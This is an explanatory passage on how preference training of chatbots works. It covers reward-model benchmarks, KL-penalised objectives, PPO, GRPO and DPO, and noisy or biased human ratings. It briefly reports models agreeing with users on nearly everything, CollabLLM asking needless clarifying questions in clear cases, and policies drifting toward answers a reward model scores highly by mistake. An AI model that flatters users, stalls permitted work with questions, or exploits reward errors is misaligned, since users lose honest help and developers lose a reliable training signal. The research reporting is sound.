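*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the comparison that the RM-Bench figure comes from, in which the older models average 65% to 72%. The highest-scoring model is an open one from the company Skywork, trained on 40 million pairs. A related Skywork model, trained on less data, has the top score on RewardBench 2 but gets only 64.2% on RoleRMBench and 53.7% on the storytelling pairs. Learning to recognise wrong answers evidently doesn't carry over well to judging dialogue.

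General chatbots did no better on role-play. GPT-5 scored 67.6% and GPT-4o 69.1%, though both are now several generations old. Ding and colleagues' reward model, RoleRM, reached 88.3% after training on rankings of role-play replies. Judging by the reported percentages, RoleRMBench has only about 50 to 70 pairs in each category, so the order of the models near 70% means little. The gap to 88.3% is too wide to be chance, but RoleRM's training rankings used much the same criteria as the benchmark, so part of the gain may come from learning one team's idea of good role-play.

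Results on whether written reasoning helps reward models judge matters of taste are mixed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, compared reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, selected so that neither text had obvious errors. The scalar models averaged 52.7%, barely above chance, while one reasoning model reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The other two reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning alone can't explain the lead. The scalar average is also unreliable, because it covers only four models, one of them built for mathematics, and two have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. On RMGAP, Zhou and Li found that scalar models did better than generative ones, but many of their generative models were general chatbots not specially trained as judges.

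RMGAP also shows how much accuracy on pairs can overstate a model's ability. The best scalar models chose correctly in about 70% of pairs, but they identified the best of four answers less than half the time, since that requires getting three comparisons right at once.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose raters prefer answer B to answer A. A reward model that gives B 0.51 and A 0.50 is as accurate on this pair as one that gives B 0.9 and A 0.1. But reinforcement learning improves the policy by making high-scoring answers more likely than low-scoring ones, so the first model's small gap provides almost no signal to favor B.

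Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this using reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers a policy is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the policy produced A and B equally often and every prompt looked like this one, the variance would be 6,400 times smaller under the first reward model, and the minimum training time about 19 times longer. A policy can therefore learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a much less accurate one.

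Multiplying all the scores by a large number does not solve the problem. Developers commonly normalise scores anyway, and a reward model may separate sensible answers from gibberish by a wide margin while barely separating A from B. A policy that never writes gibberish does not benefit from that wide margin. The best reward model depends on the policy, so ranking reward models without considering the policy cannot identify it. Some of the proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same effects. In some experiments, training on an imperfect reward model gave better results than training on the true reward.

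Malik and colleagues tested how well reward models' scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark predict practical results. They first looked at best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Across 113 reward models and N = 16, the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-N results on other tasks was 0.87. They also used 17 reward models to train the same policy with reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some with top scores produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself. Most of their tasks had checkable answers, so the 0.87 correlation may not hold for conversation.

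For preferences that vary from user to user, the link looks weaker. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning, and two older benchmarks did worse. The published values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models. With so few, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

In a small example from Jian and colleagues' matched reward models, the model with the higher benchmark score did not choose better answers. The 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model beat PaTaRM on RewardBench. But when each model picked the best of eight answers from a small chatbot, the Bradley–Terry model's picks won 14.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, barely more than the 14.2% for random picks, while PaTaRM's won 20.0%. When the answers came from a stronger chatbot, both models' picks won 59.9%.

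A benchmark also uses a fixed set of answers, usually from other models, whereas in training the reward model has to score whatever the policy currently writes. Those answers change with every update and move towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

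## How the chatbot is trained against the learned reward

A policy trained only to earn high scores would eventually give the same answer to a question every time, even if that answer scored just 0.01 more than the next best. Training could also push the policy towards text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the chatbot from before preference training. For a prompt x, the aim is to maximise

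E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward over the answers y that the policy π gives. The second is the KL penalty, where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's answers and β is a number that the developer chooses. A smaller β means a smaller penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### The best policy for a given penalty

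This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each answer's probability under the reference model gets multiplied by exp(r/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, one can rewrite the objective as

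β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy has no effect on Z(x), and KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model gives the bereaved user answer A with probability 0.3 and answer B with probability 0.7. As before, A scores 0.8 more than B, which corresponds to 69% of raters preferring A. Only the difference matters, so we can set B's score to zero.

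| β | Weight of A: 0.3 × exp(0.8/β) | Weight of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.7 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 894 | 0.7 | 99.9% |

Always giving A would add 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the average reward, and the KL divergence would be log(1/0.3) = 1.20. At β = 1 the penalty is 1.20, which exceeds the gain. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.12, so the best policy gives A almost every time.

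### How a majority preference becomes the only answer

At β = 0.1, 999 users in 1,000 get answer A, although raters preferred it only 69% of the time. At β = 0.5, the figure is 68%, which nearly matches the raters' split only by coincidence. If the reference model had given A with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the result would have been 35%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the policy reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often. They call the extreme case, where the minority's choice almost disappears, preference collapse, and with no penalty a 51% majority is enough to cause it.

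The reference model can also cause collapse by itself. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models, the reference model often gave nearly all of a pair's probability to one answer. They suspect length is the cause, since every extra token lowers a text's probability. The reward model split the same pairs much more evenly, so even at β = 1 the final policy would often reflect the reference model's probabilities more than the raters' judgements.

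GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider β = 0.001, a value they describe as common. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, that one ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When two answers have the same score, their relative probabilities never change. So if raters had split evenly between A and B, the policy would still give A 30% of the time at any β, and a good answer that was rare before training would stay rare. On this account, even a perfect optimiser would reduce variety, because the objective's best solution has little of it.

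Researchers have proposed several remedies. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold so that the best policy produces each of them equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each answer's reward by its probability, which favours good answers that are still rare. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, but the smaller of their two models then produced gibberish, because nothing kept its output close to ordinary language. They had to keep the KL penalty for text to which the reference model assigns a low probability. This version reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29% for one model and 41% for the other.

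Whether the lost variety matters depends on why the raters disagreed. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people share, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. If the 31% who preferred B did so because they believed a false claim in it, the model should almost always give A. If they liked B's brevity, training removes a style that almost a third of people prefer. Copying the 69–31 split wouldn't help the bereaved user much, since she would get one style or the other by chance. She needs a chatbot that adapts to her, but a single score for each answer contains no information about who prefers what.

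### Learning from sampled answers

No computer can calculate the exact solution for a real chatbot, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible texts. One of the models in Xiao and colleagues' experiments has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Policy-gradient methods use sampled texts instead.

InstructGPT used a policy-gradient method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Each round has five steps:

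1. The policy writes an answer to a prompt. No person has to rate it, so OpenAI could use 31,000 customer prompts without any human labels.
2. The reward model scores the answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is this answer's contribution to the KL penalty. It does this token by token.
4. Another network, the value function, predicts the reward that the policy can expect on average. The actual reward minus this prediction is the advantage.
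5. The algorithm raises the probability of the answer's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the penalty is zero. If the policy produces answer A with probability 0.3 and answer B with probability 0.7, and their scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the average reward is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.64. Subtracting this average from each score gives an advantage of 0.56 for A and −0.24 for B, so training makes A more likely.

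PPO also limits the size of each step. If ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one and Â is the advantage, PPO maximises

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â),

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of one of A's tokens by more than 20% brings no further gain in that round. One lucky score therefore can't change the policy drastically.

The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. Suppose β = 1 and training has raised A's probability to 0.6. After the penalty, A's reward is 1.2 − log(0.6/0.3) = 0.51 and B's is 0.4 − log(0.4/0.7) = 0.96. Because B's reward is now higher, the next updates raise B's probability. The probabilities settle when A's is about 0.49, where both answers have a reward of 0.71.

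In practice the penalty protects less than this suggests, because it covers only the prompts in the training set. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 newsletter post, notes that a large model has enough parameters to change substantially while still satisfying the constraint on the data developers measure.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value function. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

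advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If a group of four contains one answer like A and three like B, the rewards are 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so A's advantage is 1.73 and each B's is −0.58. The rest works much as in PPO, with clipping and a KL penalty. GRPO avoids training another large network, but because it divides by the standard deviation, a meaningless difference in reward can count for as much as a large one. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 would give exactly the same advantages as the rewards above.

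### InstructGPT's results

In 2022, OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. Some of this gain came from first training InstructGPT to imitate answers that contractors wrote. A better measure of what preference training added is InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against a model of the same size that had only imitated those answers.

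The improvement went beyond tone. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Contractors who had provided none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had, so the preference wasn't limited to the raters who trained it. However, both groups came from the same vendors. Only 8% of the customers' prompts were chat. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports that PPO made the model worse at some standard language tests. OpenAI reduced this decline by mixing in updates that raised the probability of text from the original training data.

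### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers during training. It starts from the exact solution and rearranges it to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can calculate Z(x), but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Z(x) therefore cancels:

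P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The policy's own probabilities have taken the place of the scores. Training minimises −log P for each rater's choice, the same loss as for a reward model, but it adjusts the chatbot directly.

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. At β = 0.1, the policy must multiply the odds of A against B by exp(8), or about 3,000, to predict that 69% of raters prefer A. It then gives A 99.9% of the time, as in the table above. DPO changes how the policy is trained, but the trained policy's answers still have little variety.

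DPO is simpler, but in its basic form it learns only from a fixed set of pairs. If the policy starts opening every reply with "trust your heart", PPO's reward model scores the new replies and may mark them down. DPO doesn't score new replies, so it discourages the habit only if something similar appears among the rejected answers. Its loss also depends only on how A's probability changes relative to B's, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely and a third answer, which no rater has seen, becomes more likely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the implied reward is unreliable for answers that the reference model rarely gives. This matters when developers reuse pairs that another model wrote. In such cases, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model on the preferred answers.

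In the paper that introduced DPO, it did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and replying to single messages, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later studies cited by Xiao and colleagues found DPO worse than PPO, possibly because the policy's answers had drifted away from those in the fixed data. According to the Interconnects post, too, much of PPO's advantage probably comes from training on fresh answers. Developers can get some of that benefit with online DPO, in which they repeatedly sample new pairs of answers from the current policy, have them judged and apply DPO again.

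### Giving credit for a question that pays off later

InstructGPT's training treated each answer as a complete episode, so the reward for a reply did not depend on what happened later in the conversation. The question in Answer B therefore gets no reward for the better advice it makes possible later. Raters who judge one reply at a time also give it too little credit.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, compared whole conversations rather than single replies. To divide the credit for each verdict among the replies, they also trained a network to predict it from each point in the conversation. A reply earns credit if the conversation turns out better than the network predicted.

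One experiment compared training on whole conversations with training on single turns, using simulated lessons in which one small language model taught a topic to another that played the student. Google's Gemini Ultra judged the results. With models of 3 billion parameters, it preferred RLHF on whole conversations to RLHF on single turns 82% of the time. A version of Nash learning for whole conversations won more than 90% of comparisons with single-turn RLHF. With models of 770 million parameters, the figures were only 55% and 72%. No people took part, so these figures show how well the results matched Gemini's preferences, which had also supplied the training signal.

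In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The reply's reward is the average score of these simulated conversations, which combines success at the task, a penalty for length and an AI judge's mark for engagement. In one example, a user asked for code without giving all the details. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the reply that guessed them wrongly, but the forward-looking reward was much higher for the reply that asked for them.

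After training on coding conversations with this reward, an 8-billion-parameter model asked many more clarifying questions on an unrelated test:

| Model | Asked a question when the request was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before this training | 16% | 90% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 72% |

The last column shows the cost. CollabLLM asked an unnecessary question in more than a quarter of the clear cases.

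Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with an AI assistant over at least eight turns. Compared with the original Llama model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Instructing the original model to ask questions worked less well than CollabLLM, because it often asked needless ones. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Some CollabLLM users had to repeat information they had already given.

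CollabLLM also includes a small test of whether fresh data helps. Continuing with online DPO after DPO on fixed data improved task scores on all three of its training tasks, by 0.4 to 1 percentage point. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than the fresh data.

These tasks suit the method because each has a target, such as a finished article or a working program. A simulated user can make up an answer to "What would you live on?", but can't show whether the bereaved user is glad a year later that she kept her job. Simulating a few turns ahead rewards useful questions, but a judge still has to rate the final advice.

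### Recent training for open-ended answers

In May 2026, Cao, Peng and colleagues published *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, which presents a method meant to improve answers while losing less variety. The policy writes a group of answers, as in GRPO, and the algorithm pairs them at random. An AI judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the algorithm discards the pair if the two verdicts conflict. Winners get a positive reward and losers a negative one. Longer winners get a smaller reward. For example, if the shortest winner in the group has 60 words, one with 180 words gets a third of the full reward. A diversity term adds a bonus for answers whose meaning is far from the average of a small group. The algorithm converts the totals into advantages as in GRPO.

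The researchers tested the method, PPR-GDE, on role-play. The results for their 3-billion-parameter model include scores for staying in character and answering basic questions in character, and the number of clusters of meaning in a group of answers.

| Training | Staying in character | Basic answers | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| PPO | 4.71 | 2.74 | 1.54 |
| GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
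| PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |

All three methods reduced variety, and PPR-GDE reduced it least. Without its diversity term, PPR-GDE produced 1.84 clusters, fewer than GRPO, so comparing answers in pairs did not improve variety by itself. Adding the term raised the count to 2.27 but lowered the score for basic answers from 2.81 to 2.60. When Cao and colleagues kept the diversity term but replaced the pairwise choices with ordinary scores, the count rose to 7.67 and the score for staying in character fell to 4.22, so variety is evidently easy to increase at the expense of quality. These results come from automatic evaluation of models with at most 3 billion parameters, and it isn't clear that people would notice the difference.

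General-purpose chatbots also have to learn mathematics and coding, so developers use different rewards for different prompts. *What Broke & Why* advises making tasks verifiable wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the open model of that name, describes a typical mixture. Programs check logic, code and whether the model followed instructions, while a language model checks answers in science and mathematics. For prompts with no checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response. The response's reward is its estimated chance of beating the reference, minus a penalty for length. The developers also reduce the reward model's own training reward when it picks the right winner for bad reasons, which improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every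 benchmark they tried.

Some prompts need both a learned preference reward and a reward for passing a correctness check. The two are usually added together with weights, but then a high preference score can outweigh a factual error. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks answers by whether they pass the check and uses preferences only to order those with the same result. It reports consistent gains over standard methods, using preferences from a model that judges steps of reasoning. For the bereaved user's question, this rule would rank an answer with a correct statement about unemployment benefit above one with a false statement, however warm the second one was. It would need a reliable way to check the statement, and if both answers passed, the choice between backing her resignation and suggesting leave would still depend on the learned preferences.

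## Careless, rushed and unformed ratings

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes this rate as quite high for such a complex task. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the usual screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In both groups, two people who read the same answers under the same instructions picked different winners about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random.

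### What 73% agreement can mean

Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, that every rater finds it with the same probability q, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this to 0.73 gives q = 0.84, so each rater would be right 84% of the time and the majority of three would be right 93% of the time. A developer could therefore improve accuracy by paying for more votes.

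Different situations can produce the same 73% agreement. If 46% of pairs have an obvious winner and raters choose at random on the rest, agreement is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73, and more votes on the hard pairs add no information. If the choice is a matter of taste and 84% of people prefer the same answer in every pair, two random people again agree 73% of the time, although nobody has made a mistake. Shared bias also produces agreement, since raters who all pick the longer answer agree every time, whatever its quality.

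The 84% figure rests on assumptions that fit conversation badly. Answer A, which warmly backs resigning, may be no better or worse than B, which asks about money and suggests leave. Raters' mistakes aren't independent either, because a confident but false claim about unemployment benefit would mislead most of them. Some pairs are also much harder to judge than others. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, which the formula would translate into accuracies of 77% and 89%. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Much of their disagreement probably came from details that one of them had missed, though people who talk also persuade each other.

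The summary data allow a rough test of the coin-toss explanation. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. If raters had been tossing coins on the hard pairs, the majority would have done no better than one person. If mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every pair, the majority would have reached about 79%. The observed 77% is closer to 79% than to 72%, but the margins of error on such figures are several points, and a stable 84–16 split in taste would also produce 79%. Extra votes therefore seem to help, but we can't tell from these figures whether they outvote mistakes or a minority's taste.

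Higher agreement does not guarantee better data either. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers achieved high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

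Random errors, unlike systematic ones, favour neither answer. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that 69% of raters prefer A, which puts its score 0.8 above B's. If 30% of raters start choosing at random, A wins 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 63% of the votes and the gap shrinks to 0.55. A still scores higher, and would even if most raters chose at random, provided the developer collected enough comparisons to detect a small majority.

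Now suppose that only 40% of careful raters prefer A, the longer answer, and that 30% of all raters always pick the longer answer. A wins 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 58% of the votes.

| Raters | Votes for A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 40% | −0.41 |
| 30% toss a coin | 43% | −0.28 |
| 30% always pick the longer answer | 58% | +0.32 |

The order reverses when more than one rater in six picks by length. Collecting more ratings then only makes the developer more confident in the wrong order. The agreement rate would barely change, since two raters chosen at random agree 52% of the time in the first row and 51% in the last.

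Training then magnifies the mistake. If β = 0.1 and the reference model gives A 30% of the time, the best policy gives A less than 1% of the time under the first row's scores and 92% under the last row's.

### Five-minute tasks, borrowed judgements and sabotage

Rushed raters have good reason to rely on something as visible as length. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers, including raters on Google projects, by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. About 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. One fact-checker on Google projects had five minutes per task and was closely monitored. Another contractor recalled the person in charge of Google's rating projects warning them to get their times down or lose their jobs.

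Pay adds to the pressure to rush. A worker at the vendor Telus said that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task is paid for five. A former worker on the Outlier platform said they had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Most respondents (86%) also found the requirements for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. The median wage was $15 an hour, compared with the $50 or more that Project Lily's contractors earn.

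The union and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may have been more likely to reply. Many respondents also did other work, such as rating search results or moderating videos. The survey did not compare hurried ratings with unhurried ones. Still, a rater with five minutes for two long answers can see at a glance which is longer, warmer or better laid out, but has no time to look up the rules on unemployment benefit. Time pressure therefore seems likely to produce systematic errors as well as random ones.

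Some contractors have a chatbot judge the answers for them. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that vendors had dismissed several people working on OpenAI projects for this. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. An internal document forbids them to use detection software, which it describes as unreliable, or to tell contractors what made them suspicious. Mercor, a vendor that had employed two of Cox's sources, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

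Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These accounts come from four anonymous people and can't show how common these practices are.

The effect on the data depends on how the rater cheats. Random choices shrink the gap between two answers' scores. A deliberately wrong choice does twice as much damage as a coin toss because it also cancels an honest vote, but raters who do this would have to outnumber honest ones to reverse the order. Judgements copied from an AI are harder to deal with, because contractors who paste both answers into the same chatbot will tend to submit the same verdict and repeat any bias the chatbot has. The small language models in Dsouza and Kovatchev's test agreed strongly with each other, so if more contractors secretly used AI, the agreement rate could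 rise and make the data look better.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) deliberately swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs from four public preference data sets, then trained reward models with up to 7 billion parameters. The data sets included Anthropic's 2022 dialogues, known as HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback, in which a language model supplied the preferences. Swapping 30% of the labels moves the vote shares as much as replacing 60% with coin tosses would. The table shows how much of their best accuracy the reward models kept after such a swap.

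| Reward model built from | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that accuracy barely falls until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the model's best, which makes the results look better than they are, because a model that guesses still gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it, and the 78.9% in the table would mean an accuracy of 55%. Most of the other results do show robustness to wrong labels.

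The reward models were robust because their predictions moved towards 50% without crossing it. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss this damage, even though smaller gaps between scores can slow the policy's training. Predictions moved towards 50% faster on HH-RLHF than on UltraFeedback, and Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. The two answers in an HH-RLHF pair also tend to be more alike, which probably made it harder for raters to choose. All the added errors were random, so the experiment can't show how a reward model copes with raters who consistently favour longer answers.

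More carefully curated data can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues compare results on the part of RewardBench that tests whether a reward model can tell a great answer from a merely good one. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model stayed below 55%, close to guessing, after training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored no higher than 60% with HH-RLHF or two other data sets, but above 80% with HelpSteer2, the ratings to which Wang and colleagues later added preferences. Because the base model was the same, the data must account for most of the Llama 3 model's improvement. But HelpSteer2 also has different prompts and answers, so the improvement can't all be due to its labels.

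Discarding disputed judgements from the added preferences raised weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.88, but the increase is not evidence that the remaining labels are correct.

### Repairing labels after collection

A developer can also try to correct labels that raters have already given. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had eight leading reward models score both answers in each HH-RLHF pair. In 7% of pairs, all eight gave the higher score to the answer the rater had rejected, and in another 19%, five to seven did. Some of these labels look like mistakes. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the rater preferred a reply that suggested talking to the dog and letting it explain what it needed over one that suggested a bed and toys.

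The researchers then had three people reread 160 pairs and explain their verdicts, with the option of calling both answers good or both bad. When most of these readers sided with all eight reward models against the original label, the researchers found a clear mistake by the original rater in 64% of cases. The readers also disagreed among themselves, mostly because they differed over how serious a fault was (37%), cared about different qualities (29%) or faced a question that depended on the user's tastes (28%). One common dispute was whether a direct answer was better than a reply that asked for more information, much like the choice between A and B. These percentages are rough because there were only 40 pairs at each level of agreement.

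Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the data automatically. They reversed every label that all eight reward models contradicted. They also deleted pairs from the harmlessness data whose labels only one to three reward models supported, because both answers in such pairs were often bad. They kept most of the other disputed pairs, treating the disagreements as differences of opinion. The resulting dataset is called HH-Clean. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on it with DPO won or tied 77% of comparisons against the same model trained on the original data. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, which covered only 100 prompts.

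Accuracy in predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%, but this gain is harder to interpret because the researchers tested each model on its own test set. If they also cleaned the HH-Clean test pairs, they made the test easier by reversing or deleting labels that are hard for reward models to predict.

Reward models are good at catching isolated slips but can't catch a bias they share with the raters. If raters and models both favour long answers, all eight models may agree with a rater who wrongly chose A. The models could also override the label of a rater who had noticed something they missed, such as a false statement about unemployment benefit. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking raters to recheck a label when every reward model contradicts it, which would at least let such a rater defend the choice.

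### Answers without a settled preference

These repairs assume that the rater has a preference and sometimes fails to report it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in "Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences", using evidence from survey research and psychology.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same policy question months apart, their answers often barely correlated. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, and a rater who has to choose between two equally bland greetings may well give one.

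Other people form a judgement only when someone asks, and they build it from whatever comes to mind. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. People choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate, although the facts are the same. A rater who has just judged a question about debt might think of money first and pick answer B, but the same rater might pick A after editing a condolence letter.

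Raters with firm preferences can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, so they may choose different answers even if they agree about each answer's strengths and weaknesses.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose several checks:

| Check | What inconsistent ratings suggest |
|---|---|
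| Show the same item again later | A non-attitude |
| Reword the item but keep its meaning | A constructed preference |
| Swap the order of the answers | A rater taking shortcuts |
| Compare items that involve the same value | No coherent position |

None of these checks would catch a rater who consistently interprets "helpful" in an unexpected way. Detecting this requires interviewing raters or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

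They tried the first check on PRISM, a data set in which people scored chatbot replies. In 136 of 683 pairs of near-duplicate items scored by the same person, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The replies were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, so some of the other score gaps may reflect real differences between replies. In 44 of the 65, the same chatbot had written both replies. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

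The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected the 44 for being inconsistent, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. They also judged for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so an inconsistent score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude almost by definition.

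The second check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and in 16.7% of cases a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Two of these pairs illustrate random and systematic error. For a question about reverse-engineering software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average was 48 for one wording and 49 for the other, so the changes cancelled out. For the reactor request, 24% changed their score by that much, and the averages were 80 and 65. The wording had shifted the group's average, and adding raters would not have corrected that.

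Ghafouri and colleagues also state that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points, but their detailed results support a weaker claim. The 13.2 points are the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of the raters, who judged requests more harshly, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. In simulated panels of five raters, the verdict flipped for 17 requests when only the more consistent half could vote, but also for 11 when only the less consistent half could, so some of the flips probably come from changing who is on the panel, regardless of how consistent they are.

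Another weakness is that their measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. Other things being equal, a rater who gives a mild privacy question 20 and a dangerous one 90 looks less consistent than one who gives both 90. The link between consistency and strictness may therefore come partly from people who judge a request by its topic.

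### Whether a noisy preference is still a preference

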